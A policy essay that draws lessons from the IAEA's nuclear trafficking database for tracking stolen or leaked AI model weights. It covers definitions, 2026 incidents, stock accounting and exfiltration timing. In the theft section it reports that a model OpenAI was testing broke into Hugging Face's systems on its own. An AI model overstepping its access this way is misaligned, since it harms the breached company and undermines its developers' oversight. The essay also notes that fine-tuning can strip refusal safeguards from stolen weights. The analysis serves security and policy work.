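# Lessons from trafficking registries for sensitive materials for tracking leaked AI models

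## Stolen AI models and the systems that track dangerous materials

A stolen AI model is a copy of a trained model taken without the developer's permission. No international register of such thefts appears to exist. Governments have spent decades building a register and other controls for nuclear and radioactive material. They began to coordinate export controls in the 1970s and signed emergency treaties in 1986. Since 1995 they have reported lost and stolen material to the Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear agency in the United Nations system. Some of these measures would probably work for AI models. Others depend on the material being in only one place at a time, which is true of a capsule of caesium but not of a file.

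Nobody seems to have published a scheme that maps the nuclear database onto stolen models field by field, so the comparison rests largely on inference. Researchers have, however, borrowed individual ideas from nuclear safety. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examines how ready the US government is for AI emergencies, proposes placing auditors inside AI companies, an idea modeled on nuclear safety's resident inspectors.

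### What a thief gets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They start out close to random, and training adjusts them using vast amounts of text and other data until the model's outputs are good. The weights are then fixed. To answer a question, a computer converts it into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a response. The software for this is small compared with the weights, and much of it is public. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

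Nearly all the expense of making an AI model comes before the file of weights exists. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, describes the weights as the product of months of engineering, large curated datasets and millions of dollars of computing, in a compact form that a computer can execute. A competitor who gets the file can reuse the model, alter it or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. Holding the weights is therefore close to having trained the model, though the thief doesn't get the training data or the people who could build the next version, and still needs suitable chips to run this one. A stolen model also becomes outdated quickly because the field moves so fast.

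A holder who runs the model on their own machines does get privacy, since no provider sees the requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download, investigated a break-in to its own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company ran the forensic analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, a model whose weights are public, and so kept the attacker's data and the credentials in it from leaving the company. That is a good reason for a victim to run a model itself, and a thief would value the same privacy.

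With a hosted service, by contrast, users send requests to the developer's computers, where the developer can check who is asking, filter requests and answers, keep logs and close accounts. A stolen copy has none of these controls because they are not part of the weights. Developers also train their models to refuse certain requests. This safeguard is in the weights, so a stolen copy includes it, but the holder can remove it by fine-tuning, a further round of training on examples of the holder's choosing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make this point about published models in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, and it also applies to stolen models because the holder has the weights in both cases. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted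 model at scale.

According to the same agenda, theft matters to states even if nobody misuses the copy, because a rival country that steals the weights could wipe out what may be years of technological lead and make the race between countries worse. Wasil and colleagues add that once the weights of a powerful system are out, a government may have far less ability to deal with whatever follows. They conclude that protection has to be in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

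AI models also become more valuable to thieves with each generation. Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from general release in April 2026, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Fortune (2026) reported that Mozilla used a preview of it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* says the incentives to steal Anthropic's weights "just went up significantly".

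### Theft, leak, publication and distillation

People use "stolen" and "leaked" loosely for at least four different events, and a register that mixed them up would be useless.

Theft means copying a model's weights without the developer's permission. The thief may be an outside hacker, an employee or an AI system. The intruder at Hugging Face was a model that OpenAI was testing, and it broke in on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*. A tracking scheme that lists only people and groups as possible culprits could not record an AI intruder.

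Weights have leaked when they spread beyond those allowed to hold them, whether or not anyone broke in. The best-known case is Meta's LLaMA. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a download link on a public forum. The next year the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Theft and leaks overlap in the Mistral case because the employee had no permission to pass on the weights, although the customer was allowed to hold them.

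The developer of an open-weight model chooses to let anyone download the weights. Chinese developers have embraced the practice, and researchers say it is closing the gap in capability with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some of the dangers are the same as after a theft. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can take a release back, and that it is hard to tell legitimate uses of public weights from malicious ones. But after a deliberate release, nothing is missing, the developer has had the chance to test the model first, and there is no incident to report.

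Published models still matter for judging how serious a theft is. Bengio and colleagues describe assessing a release by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. The same measure seems right for stolen weights. A theft may matter a great deal if no equally capable model is already available to download, but otherwise it hurts the owner and changes little for everyone else.

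Distillation differs from the other cases because no weights are taken. It means training one model on another's outputs, which copies abilities and produces a new model with different weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but in September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based companies had run large campaigns to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Politicians may well call that theft, but a register of missing weights would have nothing to record, since the only traces are in the original developer's usage logs and in the new model's behavior.

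That leaves theft and leak as the events that a register of stolen models would have to cover.

### The known record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. They presumably define theft narrowly, since the LLaMA and Mistral leaks were public by then. The finding covers only thefts that somebody noticed, confirmed and made public, and a theft can be hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and mention other kinds of break-ins at leading companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems.

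Several incidents in 2026 came close to the theft of model weights, but none was clearly a theft. In March Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the weights were not exposed, and the company blamed a packaging mistake. In April unauthorised users gained access to Mythos. Using a model does not give someone its weights, so this was not weight theft either, based on what is public. One person whom Fortune interviewed inferred that if a random online forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess that cannot be checked against any register.

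The closest case is that of Fireworks AI, an American company that trains and runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered someone using its internal credentials. It began telling customers the next day, and at first had detected no unauthorised access to their models or datasets, according to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). On 23 October attackers hit an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and a day later they used that access to reach the machines and run their own job. On 9 November Fireworks said the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

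The incident is, at best, a partly confirmed theft of weights. Both 林 and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, say explicitly that the models were weights. But 杨 calls them unfinished, which suggests models still in training, while "incomplete" could equally mean fragments of finished ones. The accounts also differ on when it happened. Claims Journal ties the models to the first intrusion, and 杨 describes the wider loss of customer data as a result of the second. Access to the models also doesn't prove that they were copied. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes that the criminals stole "AI-specific data" but doesn't mention weights.

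A company has confirmed unauthorised access to some customers' partial weights, but there still seems to be no public confirmation that anyone has stolen a finished model from a leading developer. There may be other cases that never made the news.

The Fireworks attackers probably weren't after models. The company linked the breaches to "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials for AI services and resell the access. Greig cites incident responders at Google who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims. If thieves looking for credentials can also reach a company's weights, the danger extends beyond spies who set out to steal models. Weights are also exposed outside the developer's own buildings. *CloakLM* notes that companies tend to train models on tightly controlled clusters but serve them from rented chips and shared data centres in many places,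 where the same weights remain unchanged through millions of requests.

### Three kinds of system

An incident database helps people learn from past incidents. The ITDB collects states' voluntary reports of material out of regulatory control, which means material that is lost, stolen, abandoned or otherwise no longer under the supervision the law requires. A single report may not be very informative, but a few hundred can show what goes missing, from what sort of site, and where it tends to turn up. National authorities remain responsible for recovering the material.

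Emergency treaties are for responding. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Swedish monitoring stations picked up the fallout before the Soviet government had announced anything. Later that year states adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One obliges a country to give prompt notice of a nuclear accident that could send dangerous radiation across a border. The other lets a country ask fellow members, or the IAEA, for help in a radiological emergency and sets the terms on which they give it. (Theft from a storeroom does not by itself set off the duty to notify. The trigger is a release, or a likely one.)

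Export controls are meant to prevent sensitive items from reaching the wrong people. A government lists these items, and anyone who wants to send one abroad needs an export licence. The lists can include information as well as goods, so emailing a design may need a licence just as shipping a pump does. A buyer refused by one country can try another, so exporting countries agree on common lists. For nuclear goods, they do this through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Licensing can't stop a thief, who won't apply for a licence, but the rules may still let prosecutors bring charges.

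### Five tests

None of these systems does everything needed, even for uranium. The answers to five questions determine whether a part of one is worth copying for AI models.

1. Do the people who run the system hear of the event? Someone has to notice the loss and then choose, or be obliged, to report it. A storekeeper can count radioactive sources. Counting the copies of a file shows only the copies one knows about.
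2. Do they hear in time to do anything? Fireworks took 34 days from discovering the first intrusion to announcing that models were involved. For a database that exists to spot trends, a delay like that is tolerable. For stopping a copy from spreading it is probably far too long.
3. Can they identify the item? A report of a stolen model helps nobody who later comes across a suspicious one unless there is some way to tell that the two are the same, including after the thief has altered it.
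4. Does acting on the report limit the harm? With a radioactive source this usually means finding it and locking it up. With weights, recovering one copy may achieve nothing, so the measure has to be how far the response restricts the use and spread of the rest.
5. Do members keep reporting? A company that admits a theft risks lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a second attack, and a government admits a weakness to its rivals. This test pulls against the first two, because strict deadlines and wide circulation bring in more news sooner from those who comply, and give everyone else a reason to keep quiet.

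## How the IAEA's trafficking database works and what it records

The IAEA set up the ITDB after a series of nuclear smuggling cases in the early 1990s, the first to be documented. Governments asked the agency for help, its Board of Governors requested a database in March 1995, and that August the agency invited states to start sending reports. Today 145 states take part. The fullest public account of how the database works is probably the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States’ Points of Contact* (2023), a manual for the officials who send and receive the reports.

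### One report from start to finish

Suppose thieves steal a construction firm's van with a gauge in the back that contains a small sealed source of caesium-137. The firm holds a licence for the source, so it reports the loss to the national regulator as well as the police. Reporting to the IAEA is the job of the point of contact, the official whom the state names to send and receive incident reports. The firm and the police would not normally report to the IAEA themselves.

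The point of contact may never hear about an incident. The IAEA warns that police forces sometimes report cases under investigation only to the judicial authorities, and it advises states to decide in advance who should tell the point of contact what. Its list of possible sources includes regulators, police, intelligence services, customs, hospitals and metal recyclers, because each tends to come across different incidents. For example, a licensed firm may notice that material is missing from its inventory, and an unlicensed scrapyard may discover material when a radiation detector goes off.

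After receiving a report of an incident, the point of contact checks it, combines the accounts of the regulator and the police, and agrees with each of them what information may be shared abroad. The point of contact then fills in the incident notification form. States have been able to do this online since 2014, and can still use paper if national rules restrict sending such information electronically.

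The secretariat, meaning the IAEA staff who run the database, then notifies the points of contact of every participating state. The report appears in a password-protected area of an IAEA website under a serial number made up of the year, the month and three more digits. Each point of contact decides whom to tell in their own country. Under the IAEA's suggested model, police and regulators always hear about a theft of unknown motive, while customs officers and licence holders hear case by case. Canada keeps two distribution groups. The larger one, mostly police, intelligence and border officers, gets reports of incidents that are or may be connected to trafficking. The smaller one gets every report, so that someone reviews even the trivial cases for lessons.

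If a scrapyard in a neighbouring country later finds a gauge, officials there can compare its markings, or a photograph, with the reports. The two countries' points of contact can talk directly, which also helps them avoid entering the same incident twice. The first state should then update its original report to record the recovery and resubmit it. Otherwise, the gauge is still counted as unrecovered.

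### What the form asks

Part 1 of the form holds the basic facts. A report needs at least these:

- the date of the incident
- its location
- its group, which depends on whether there is a link to trafficking
- its type, such as theft or loss
- the material, if anyone knows what it was
- whether the authorities have the material back under control

Part 2 describes what happened. It can include what sort of person was responsible, their motive and the status of the investigation, but the IAEA tells states to leave out personal information about anyone involved. A state can submit the report with only a short summary and add the rest later.

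The reporting state may restrict Part 2. Other states, and the other IAEA departments that normally receive reports, then get only Part 1 until the state lifts the restriction. A government with a prosecution under way can therefore report a missing source without revealing what the police know. This may be the form's most useful feature for anyone designing a register of stolen AI models, because a company whose weights have just been stolen will want to keep the method of the break-in secret until it has fixed the vulnerability.

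Some states complained instead that reporting a steady stream of minor cases took too much work. At the request of the points of contact, the IAEA created a batch form with fewer fields, which a state normally sends once a quarter. The form covers only contaminated items and sources weaker than 100 megabecquerels (a hundred million radioactive decays per second), and only when the incident is unrelated to trafficking. States cannot use it for thefts, however weak the source, or for nuclear material of any kind.

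### Fourteen types and three groups

Group I is for incidents with a confirmed or likely connection to trafficking or malicious use. Group II is for incidents where the state doesn't know whether there is a connection, and Group III is for those with no connection, or probably none. The 14 types fit into the groups as follows.

| Type | What it covers | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Using material to harm people, the economy or the environment | I |
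| Unauthorised trade | A deliberate sale or other transfer in which both sides believe the material is radioactive | I |
| Unauthorised movement | Deliberate transport, particularly across borders, with a suspected link to illegal trade or malicious use | I |
| Scam or fraud | Passing off harmless or fictitious material as nuclear or radioactive | I |
| Theft | Stealing material | I, II or III |
| Unauthorised possession | Holding material without permission | I, II or III |
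| Missing | A disappearance with no evidence of theft, loss or misrouting | II |
| Loss | A physical loss where the state has ruled out deliberate removal | III |
| Discovery | Finding uncontrolled material outside a licensed site | III |
| Misrouting | A shipping error that takes material to the wrong address | III |
| Unauthorised disposal | Getting rid of material without permission | III |
| Unauthorised shipment | Sending material without authorisation, with no link to trade or malicious use | III |
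| Unauthorised or undeclared storage | Material at a licensed site that the operator hasn't accounted for, or more of it than the licence allows | III |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above | III |

Theft appears in all three groups because the group depends on what the thief intended. The stolen gauge starts in Group II. The state can move the case to Group III if the police establish that the thieves only wanted the van, or to Group I if the police catch someone trying to sell the source for use in a weapon. "Missing" is a separate type for cases where officials can't yet tell theft from accident. Without this type, officials would tend to guess, and their guesses would be recorded in the statistics as facts.

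The database also includes scams in which there is no radioactive material, because a fraud may reveal an intent to acquire or supply the real thing (IAEA, 2019). Records of fakes probably also save effort, since police who come across a suspicious offer can check whether the same seller has tried it elsewhere. The drawback of including scams is that the headline number for Group I mixes real trafficking with cases where no radioactive material existed. Fake leaks of AI models would be even easier to produce, as anyone can name a large file after a famous model.

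### Who can read a report

| Reader | Part 1 | Part 2 | Other access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database staff | Yes | Yes | Everything in the restricted area |
| Participating states | Yes | Unless the reporting state restricts it | Search tool, quarterly bulletins, analysis every two years |
| The IAEA's safeguards department and emergency centre | Yes | Unless the reporting state restricts it | |
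| Participating international organisations | Yes | Never | Search tool, quarterly bulletins |
| States that haven't joined | No | No | May still send reports, and some have |
| The public | No | No | Yearly fact sheet with totals |

At most five people in each participating state can log in to the database. They may share information with officials who need it, but only for official use, and a state should not publish another state's data without its consent. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the international organisations with limited access include INTERPOL, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the World Customs Organization.

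A government can publish its own reports. Pashby (2026) obtained a list of eight such reports from the British Home Office for *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*. One concerned the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko with polonium-210, which took place in 2006 but appears under 2016, perhaps because a public inquiry reported that year.

States that trust each other very little seem to have accepted these rules. The IAEA's list of participants at the end of 2018 included India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and Russia and the United States.

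### Twenty years of revisions

The IAEA had to revise the database's design after launching it in 1995. In 1996, it split the reporting form in two so that states could withhold sensitive details. In 2000, the states' points of contact recommended widening the scope from trafficking to other unauthorised activities, including accidental movements and contaminated scrap. In 2003, the agency moved the database from its safeguards department, which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, to a new nuclear security office. The move may have reassured some governments, although the safeguards department still receives the reports.

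The secretariat began sorting incidents into three groups in 2006, but the groups did not clearly show which incidents were connected to trafficking, even though the database existed to track it. The IAEA says that difficulty agreeing on a definition of trafficking delayed a clearer distinction for many years. The points of contact approved a definition in 2015, for use only in communication within the ITDB. It covers deliberately moving or trading radioactive material, including nuclear material, without permission, especially where the motive is or may be criminal.

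A register can run for two decades without an agreed definition of what it was set up to count, but this causes problems later in its statistics. The IAEA warned in 2019 that its charts could not be compared directly with those it had published before 2017, because it had since regrouped every incident.

### No duty and no alarm

Joining the ITDB does not oblige a state to report anything. Other agreements, including the emergency conventions and the safeguards agreements that states sign with the IAEA, do impose duties, and a state does not fulfill those duties by reporting to the ITDB.

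The terms of reference encourage states to send information within 24 hours if possible, but the IAEA admits in a footnote that this is "rarely accomplished in practice". It interprets "timely" as the shortest time in which the point of contact can gather enough accurate information to complete the form. If an investigation is slow, a report can therefore arrive months after a theft and still count as timely.

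As the IAEA says, the ITDB is not an alert system or an emergency response tool. The agency runs a separate website around the clock for urgent messages, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies. A state that wants its neighbours to start looking for a dangerous source immediately should use that website or telephone.

This division of labour is sensible for radioactive sources because urgent cases have their own channel. Copying only the database for AI models would reproduce the slower part of the system and leave out that channel.

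### The figures to the end of 2025

States reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025. Nuclear Engineering International lists 359 in Group I (about 8%), 1,120 in Group II (24%) and 3,147 in Group III (68%). The 8% is a minimum for trafficking, malicious use and scams together, since some of the undetermined cases in Group II presumably belong in Group I.

In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before. The IAEA attributes the increase to states reporting older cases. The totals fit that explanation, because adding 236 to the previous year's total of 4,390 (IAEA, 2025) gives exactly the new total of 4,626. The yearly number therefore seems to count incidents in the year they are reported, even if they happened earlier, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean that more material went missing that year.

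Other increases in the record have similar causes, so the yearly counts reflect detection and reporting at least as much as loss of control. The number of incidents rose until 2007 and has since fluctuated around 180 a year, but the sharp increase in 2006 and 2007 came from a change in how one state reported. The IAEA says a rise in Group III cases between 2003 and 2005 coincided with new radiation monitors at borders and scrapyards.

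Fewer states report incidents now than a few years ago, even though more have joined. In 2018, 49 of 138 participants reported incidents. Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019* gives a figure of 36 countries for 2019, and 32 reported in 2024. These few figures are weak evidence of a trend, and a state with no incidents has nothing to report. But more than a hundred countries reported nothing, and many of them have hospitals and building sites that use radioactive sources, so it's hard to believe that none of them lost any.

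Of the 4,626 incidents, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those, about 400, happened during authorised transport, and over the past decade the share was nearly 70%. In more than 59% of the transport cases, or roughly 237, the material has not been recovered. The IAEA's press release, which Energy Jobline's *IAEA Database* (2026) reprints, puts "about 400 incidents" directly after the 59%, so readers could mistake 400 for the number of unrecovered cases. It must be the number of transport thefts, because 55% of 730 is about 400.

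The intent behind 86.6% of thefts remains undetermined, according to the 2026 fact sheet quoted by Pashby. Reporting states have confirmed a link to trafficking in nearly 4%, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Many thieves may not have cared about the radiation. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives the IAEA's view that devices containing radioactive sources attract thieves because they look valuable for resale or scrap.

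Most incidents in the database involve material that is far from usable in a nuclear bomb. About 14% involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, 60% other radioactive material, and 26% contaminated or other items. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. The database mostly captures sellers who failed, and Physics Today reports the IAEA's caution that nobody knows how many sales succeed, which makes it difficult to describe an illicit market.

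### How much the database misses

A confidential register can be checked against a public one built from open sources. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), an American research centre, built such a database for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation. According to NTI's *Global Nuclear & Radiological Trafficking Incidents Increase Between 2013 and 2014*, it recorded 155 incidents in 2013 and 170 in 2014, most of them caused by carelessness rather than crime. This is consistent with the large number of incidents in the IAEA's Group III. Since the two databases gather their cases in different ways, the broad pattern is probably real.

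The totals are also close. NTI's *Hundreds of Incidents of Lost Nuclear and Radioactive Material Logged* gives 352 incidents for 2020 and 2021 together, or 176 a year, against the IAEA's long-term average of about 180. The two lists may contain different incidents, however, so the similar totals don't show that both are nearly complete. The more than 170 cases that CNS found for 2017 came from only 14 countries (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2018), whereas 49 states reported to the IAEA the following year. The IAEA evidently receives reports from many countries where little becomes public. It is harder to say how many of the public cases are missing from the IAEA's list.

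Anyone who could match the two lists case by case could estimate how many incidents both miss. If the lists are independent, with *a* incidents on one, *b* on the other and *m* on both, the true total is about *a* × *b* / *m*. To illustrate with invented overlaps, two lists of 180 with 90 cases in common would imply about 360 incidents in all, while an overlap of 30 would imply 1,080. In practice the estimate would be too low, because officials are likely to know about thefts that make the news, so the lists aren't fully independent. A government with access to the ITDB could do this calculation, but outsiders don't have the individual records.

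According to NTI's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, the database is the only publicly available one of its kind, but updates stopped on 22 February 2023.

An earlier project, the Database on Nuclear Smuggling, Theft and Orphan Radiation Sources, began at Stanford University and later moved to the University of Salzburg. It combined government-confirmed cases with unconfirmed ones from open sources. In *Nuclear Smuggling Chains*, Zaitseva and Hand used 700 of its trafficking incidents from 1991 to 2002 to study suppliers, middlemen and buyers. Zaitseva estimated that the true amount of missing weapons-grade material could be ten times what was officially known. *Tracking nuclear material worldwide* supports this estimate with figures for other smuggling. American officials seized 10 to 40% of illegal drugs entering the country, and Russia stopped 2 to 10% of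 the illegal goods and migrants coming from Kazakhstan.

The comparison with drug smuggling is weak because drug smugglers have regular customers and established routes, and most people who try to sell stolen uranium seem to have neither. "Ten times" is better read as a sign of how little is known than as a measurement. Zaitseva made a similar point, saying "We don't know what's missing."

Another paper that drew on the Stanford and Salzburg data, *Illicit trafficking of nuclear and other radioactive material*, argues by contrast that counting contaminated scrap and abandoned sources makes the security threat harder to assess, and it filters such cases out. The ITDB's present groups partly address this, since users can search for Group I alone. The other cases are still worth collecting, because an abandoned source is available to whoever finds it and a "missing" one may turn out to have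 been stolen.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs a third kind of database, called Geiger. The IAEA describes it as an analysis platform that combines police data on radiological and nuclear incidents. It could in principle include investigations that national police never mention to the point of contact. But there don't seem to be any public figures for Geiger, so it can't serve as an outside check on the ITDB. INTERPOL also sees only Part 1 of the ITDB's reports, which limits how well its analysts could compare the two databases.

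### Whether reports lead to recoveries

The IAEA says in its press releases that reporting lost or stolen material increases the chances of recovering it. *Missing or Stolen*, an article by Gredinger and Kancsar on the IAEA's website, adds that shared information can help authorities identify and recover material, and that in some cases it has helped to link related incidents. The article gives no example, and there seems to be no public case of an ITDB report leading to the recovery of a source. Such reports could plausibly help, since a customs officer who finds an unlabelled capsule could check it against a database of serial numbers and photographs, but this doesn't show that they have led to any recoveries.

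The best public evidence on recovery compares sources by how dangerous they are. The IAEA ranks sealed sources from Category 1, where a few minutes beside an unshielded source can be fatal, down to Category 5. The recovery rate for Categories 1 to 3 is high, which the IAEA credits to the "concerted effort" of the authorities. Most incidents in Categories 4 and 5 have no follow-up report confirming recovery, though some of those sources may have been recovered without anyone reporting it.

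The 2024 figures look similar. According to a summary by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, states reported 20 thefts that year. Eighteen involved sources in the two least dangerous categories, and ten of these were still missing. The other two involved more dangerous sources, and the authorities recovered both. But another of the more dangerous sources, in Category 2, was still missing after an incident of undetermined intent. If the summary is right, that incident wasn't a theft.

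This suggests that governments recover sources when they search hard, and that they search hard when a source could kill someone. The database's contribution is unclear, because reports often arrive late and many recoveries have probably happened before any other country hears of the theft. A fair test would compare similar sources with and without a prompt international report, but nobody seems to have published one.

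There is better evidence that the database helps people learn. A country with two or three thefts a year could not tell whether thefts during transport reflected a special weakness or bad luck. The pattern is clear across 730 thefts from many countries, so regulators can see where to spend money.

### The argument over voluntary reporting

A state that joins the programme and never reports anything faces no penalty and still receives every other member's reports. The IAEA withholds its data from states outside the programme, which is a reason to join, but there is no similar reward for reporting. Because the guidelines don't ask states to confirm that they had no incidents, a well-run country with nothing to report is indistinguishable from one that doesn't look for incidents or doesn't disclose them.

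NTI also argues that because the ITDB is for official use only, it is useful only to the policymakers and nuclear security professionals who have access. Outsiders can't check whether a state's reports are complete, put pressure on a state that conceals losses, or do independent analysis that might find mistakes.

The register's defenders can point first to its membership, which includes many pairs of rival states that a binding treaty with penalties probably would not have attracted. A state that stays out is worse for the register than one that reports only occasionally. Secrecy also helps attract members, because governments can admit an embarrassing loss to other officials without it appearing in the press.

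Reporting also depends on a country's capabilities. Emina Salihovic, who works on the database for the Dutch nuclear regulator, told Gredinger and Kancsar that the Netherlands reports regularly because it has a solid detection infrastructure and clear lines for reporting what it finds. A legal duty to report would not provide either of these to a country that lacks them, and that country might then breach the duty without anyone being able to detect it.

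This last argument is convincing for poor countries but weak for rich ones. It also can't explain why the number of reporting states fell from 49 to 34 in seven years, unless detection got worse, which seems unlikely. The defenders are probably right that near-universal membership required voluntary reporting, but the critics are right that reporting is still far from universal. A yearly statement of "no incidents" from states with nothing to report would be an easy way to start finding out why.

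Voluntary reporting might work differently for AI models. Only a few companies train the models most worth stealing, so one developer that failed to report could leave a much larger gap in the records than one state out of 145 that did the same. Voluntary reporting would also be easier to judge, because with so few members everyone would know who had never filed a report.

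## What changes when the stolen thing can be copied

Systems for tracking nuclear and radioactive material rest on five assumptions that all fail, at least partly, for model weights: a theft leaves a gap in the inventory, the stolen item is in one place, detectors can find it at a border, the harm depends on the quantity, and recovering the item ends the danger.

### Counting the stock

Nuclear plants check for theft much as shops do, by comparing the stock they should have with the stock they find. The IAEA's safeguards glossary calls the difference "material unaccounted for" (MUF) and calculates it over the period between two stocktakes:

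MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 40 fuel assemblies, receives 5, sends out 3 and has 41 at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 + 5 − 3 − 41 = 1, and someone has to find out what happened to the missing assembly. When staff count whole items, MUF should be zero. Any other result points to a problem, though it may only be a bookkeeping mistake.

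At plants that process powders and liquids, the measured stock rarely matches the records exactly, because measurements have errors. The glossary gives the expected uncertainty as 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant and 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. If a plutonium plant handles 800 kg between stocktakes, 1% is 8 kg, which may be enough for a bomb. A thief could take a little at a time and stay within the error. Nuclear accounting can therefore miss some thefts, but a bigger theft still leaves a bigger gap, and better measurement makes the gap easier to see.

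Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the starting inventory plus additions, minus removals and the ending inventory. If a developer has one copy of a model and a thief copies it, MUF is 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0, even though two copies now exist. More careful counting wouldn't help, because the formula detects theft only when something is missing, and copying a file removes nothing.

A stocktake of weights could still catch an extra copy. It would appear as a negative MUF, which the glossary calls a "gain" of material. If the developer's records list 40 copies on its machines and a search finds 41, MUF is −1. In a plutonium plant, a small gain is usually measurement error, but an unexplained extra copy of a model could mean that an intruder is preparing to send it out. So a company that audits its weights should look for gains, not losses. This works only if the company searches all its machines while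 the extra copy is still on one of them.

The evidence that a model was copied is usually in the records of who read the file and what left the network, which take longer to interpret than an empty shelf. According to 林, Fireworks AI reported its October breaches to the police and hired the security firm Palo Alto Networks to do the forensic analysis, but still needed about a month to confirm that intruders had reached customers' models. The repairs that 林 lists, such as replacing credentials and isolating affected systems, protect the copies the company still has but do nothing about any copy already taken.

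### Crossing a border

Border detectors work because radioactive material gives off radiation and has to travel past them. Model weights give off no such signal, and they can travel on a portable drive or over a network, where they look much like any other data. The closest equivalent to a border is the edge of the developer's network, where staff can at least measure how much data is leaving.

The time it takes to send a model over a network depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the top open-weight models at around 1 terabyte, which halves both times. Older and smaller models take far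 less time.

| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion weights (the smallest LLaMA) | 14 GB | 2 minutes | 3 hours |
| 65 billion weights (the largest LLaMA) | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 29 hours |
| Top open-weight models | about 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| One trillion weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

Compression can shorten all of these times.

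The developer has days to notice the transfer if the connection is slow, but only hours if it is fast. The ITDB's target for reporting is 24 hours, which is rarely met, and in that time a thief with the faster connection could send out the trillion-weight file five times. Whoever receives the file can then pass it on without using the developer's network, so the first transfer is the one good chance to stop it, and that chance falls to the developer rather than a customs service. *The Closing Window* argues that once a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments should keep the developer under surveillance to make sure the weights aren't leaving.

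The IAEA plans its inspections around how long it estimates a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb. Inspectors try to detect a diversion before that time is up. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For model weights, the equivalent is the time between completing the download and running the model. A thief who already has suitable chips and software could probably run the model within days, and perhaps within hours.

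### How much is enough

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which it can't rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. A smuggler with 8 grams of plutonium would need 999 more thefts of the same size to reach a significant quantity. Most seizures of weapons-usable material have involved only grams, so the quantity needed is a real protection.

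The significant quantity of a model is one complete copy. A second copy gives the thief a spare but doesn't make the model more capable. Part of a copy is usually worth much less than its share of the file, because each answer depends on a long chain of calculations through the model. A thief with half the weights may have nothing usable without a lot of further training, so it matters what Fireworks meant by "incomplete models".

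Unlike someone who sells 8 kg of plutonium, someone who sells a model's weights still has them afterward, and the buyer can sell them again. One theft can quickly create many holders. But each sale creates a competitor, which should push the price down. A thief who wants money may earn more by keeping the file private and selling access to it, much as criminals already use stolen credentials to resell access to AI services. A government that stole a model for an advantage over its rivals would have even less reason to share it. These motives may slow the spread of some stolen models, but they don't apply to a holder who wants attention or believes that models should be free.

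### Finding every copy

When the police recover a stolen gauge, the incident is over. Recovering a file ends the danger only if they recover every copy.

Suppose 20 people hold copies, and the police have a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. On average, two holders escape. To have a 90% chance of finding everyone, the police would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each holder. With 100 holders and a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all of them is about 1 in 38,000.

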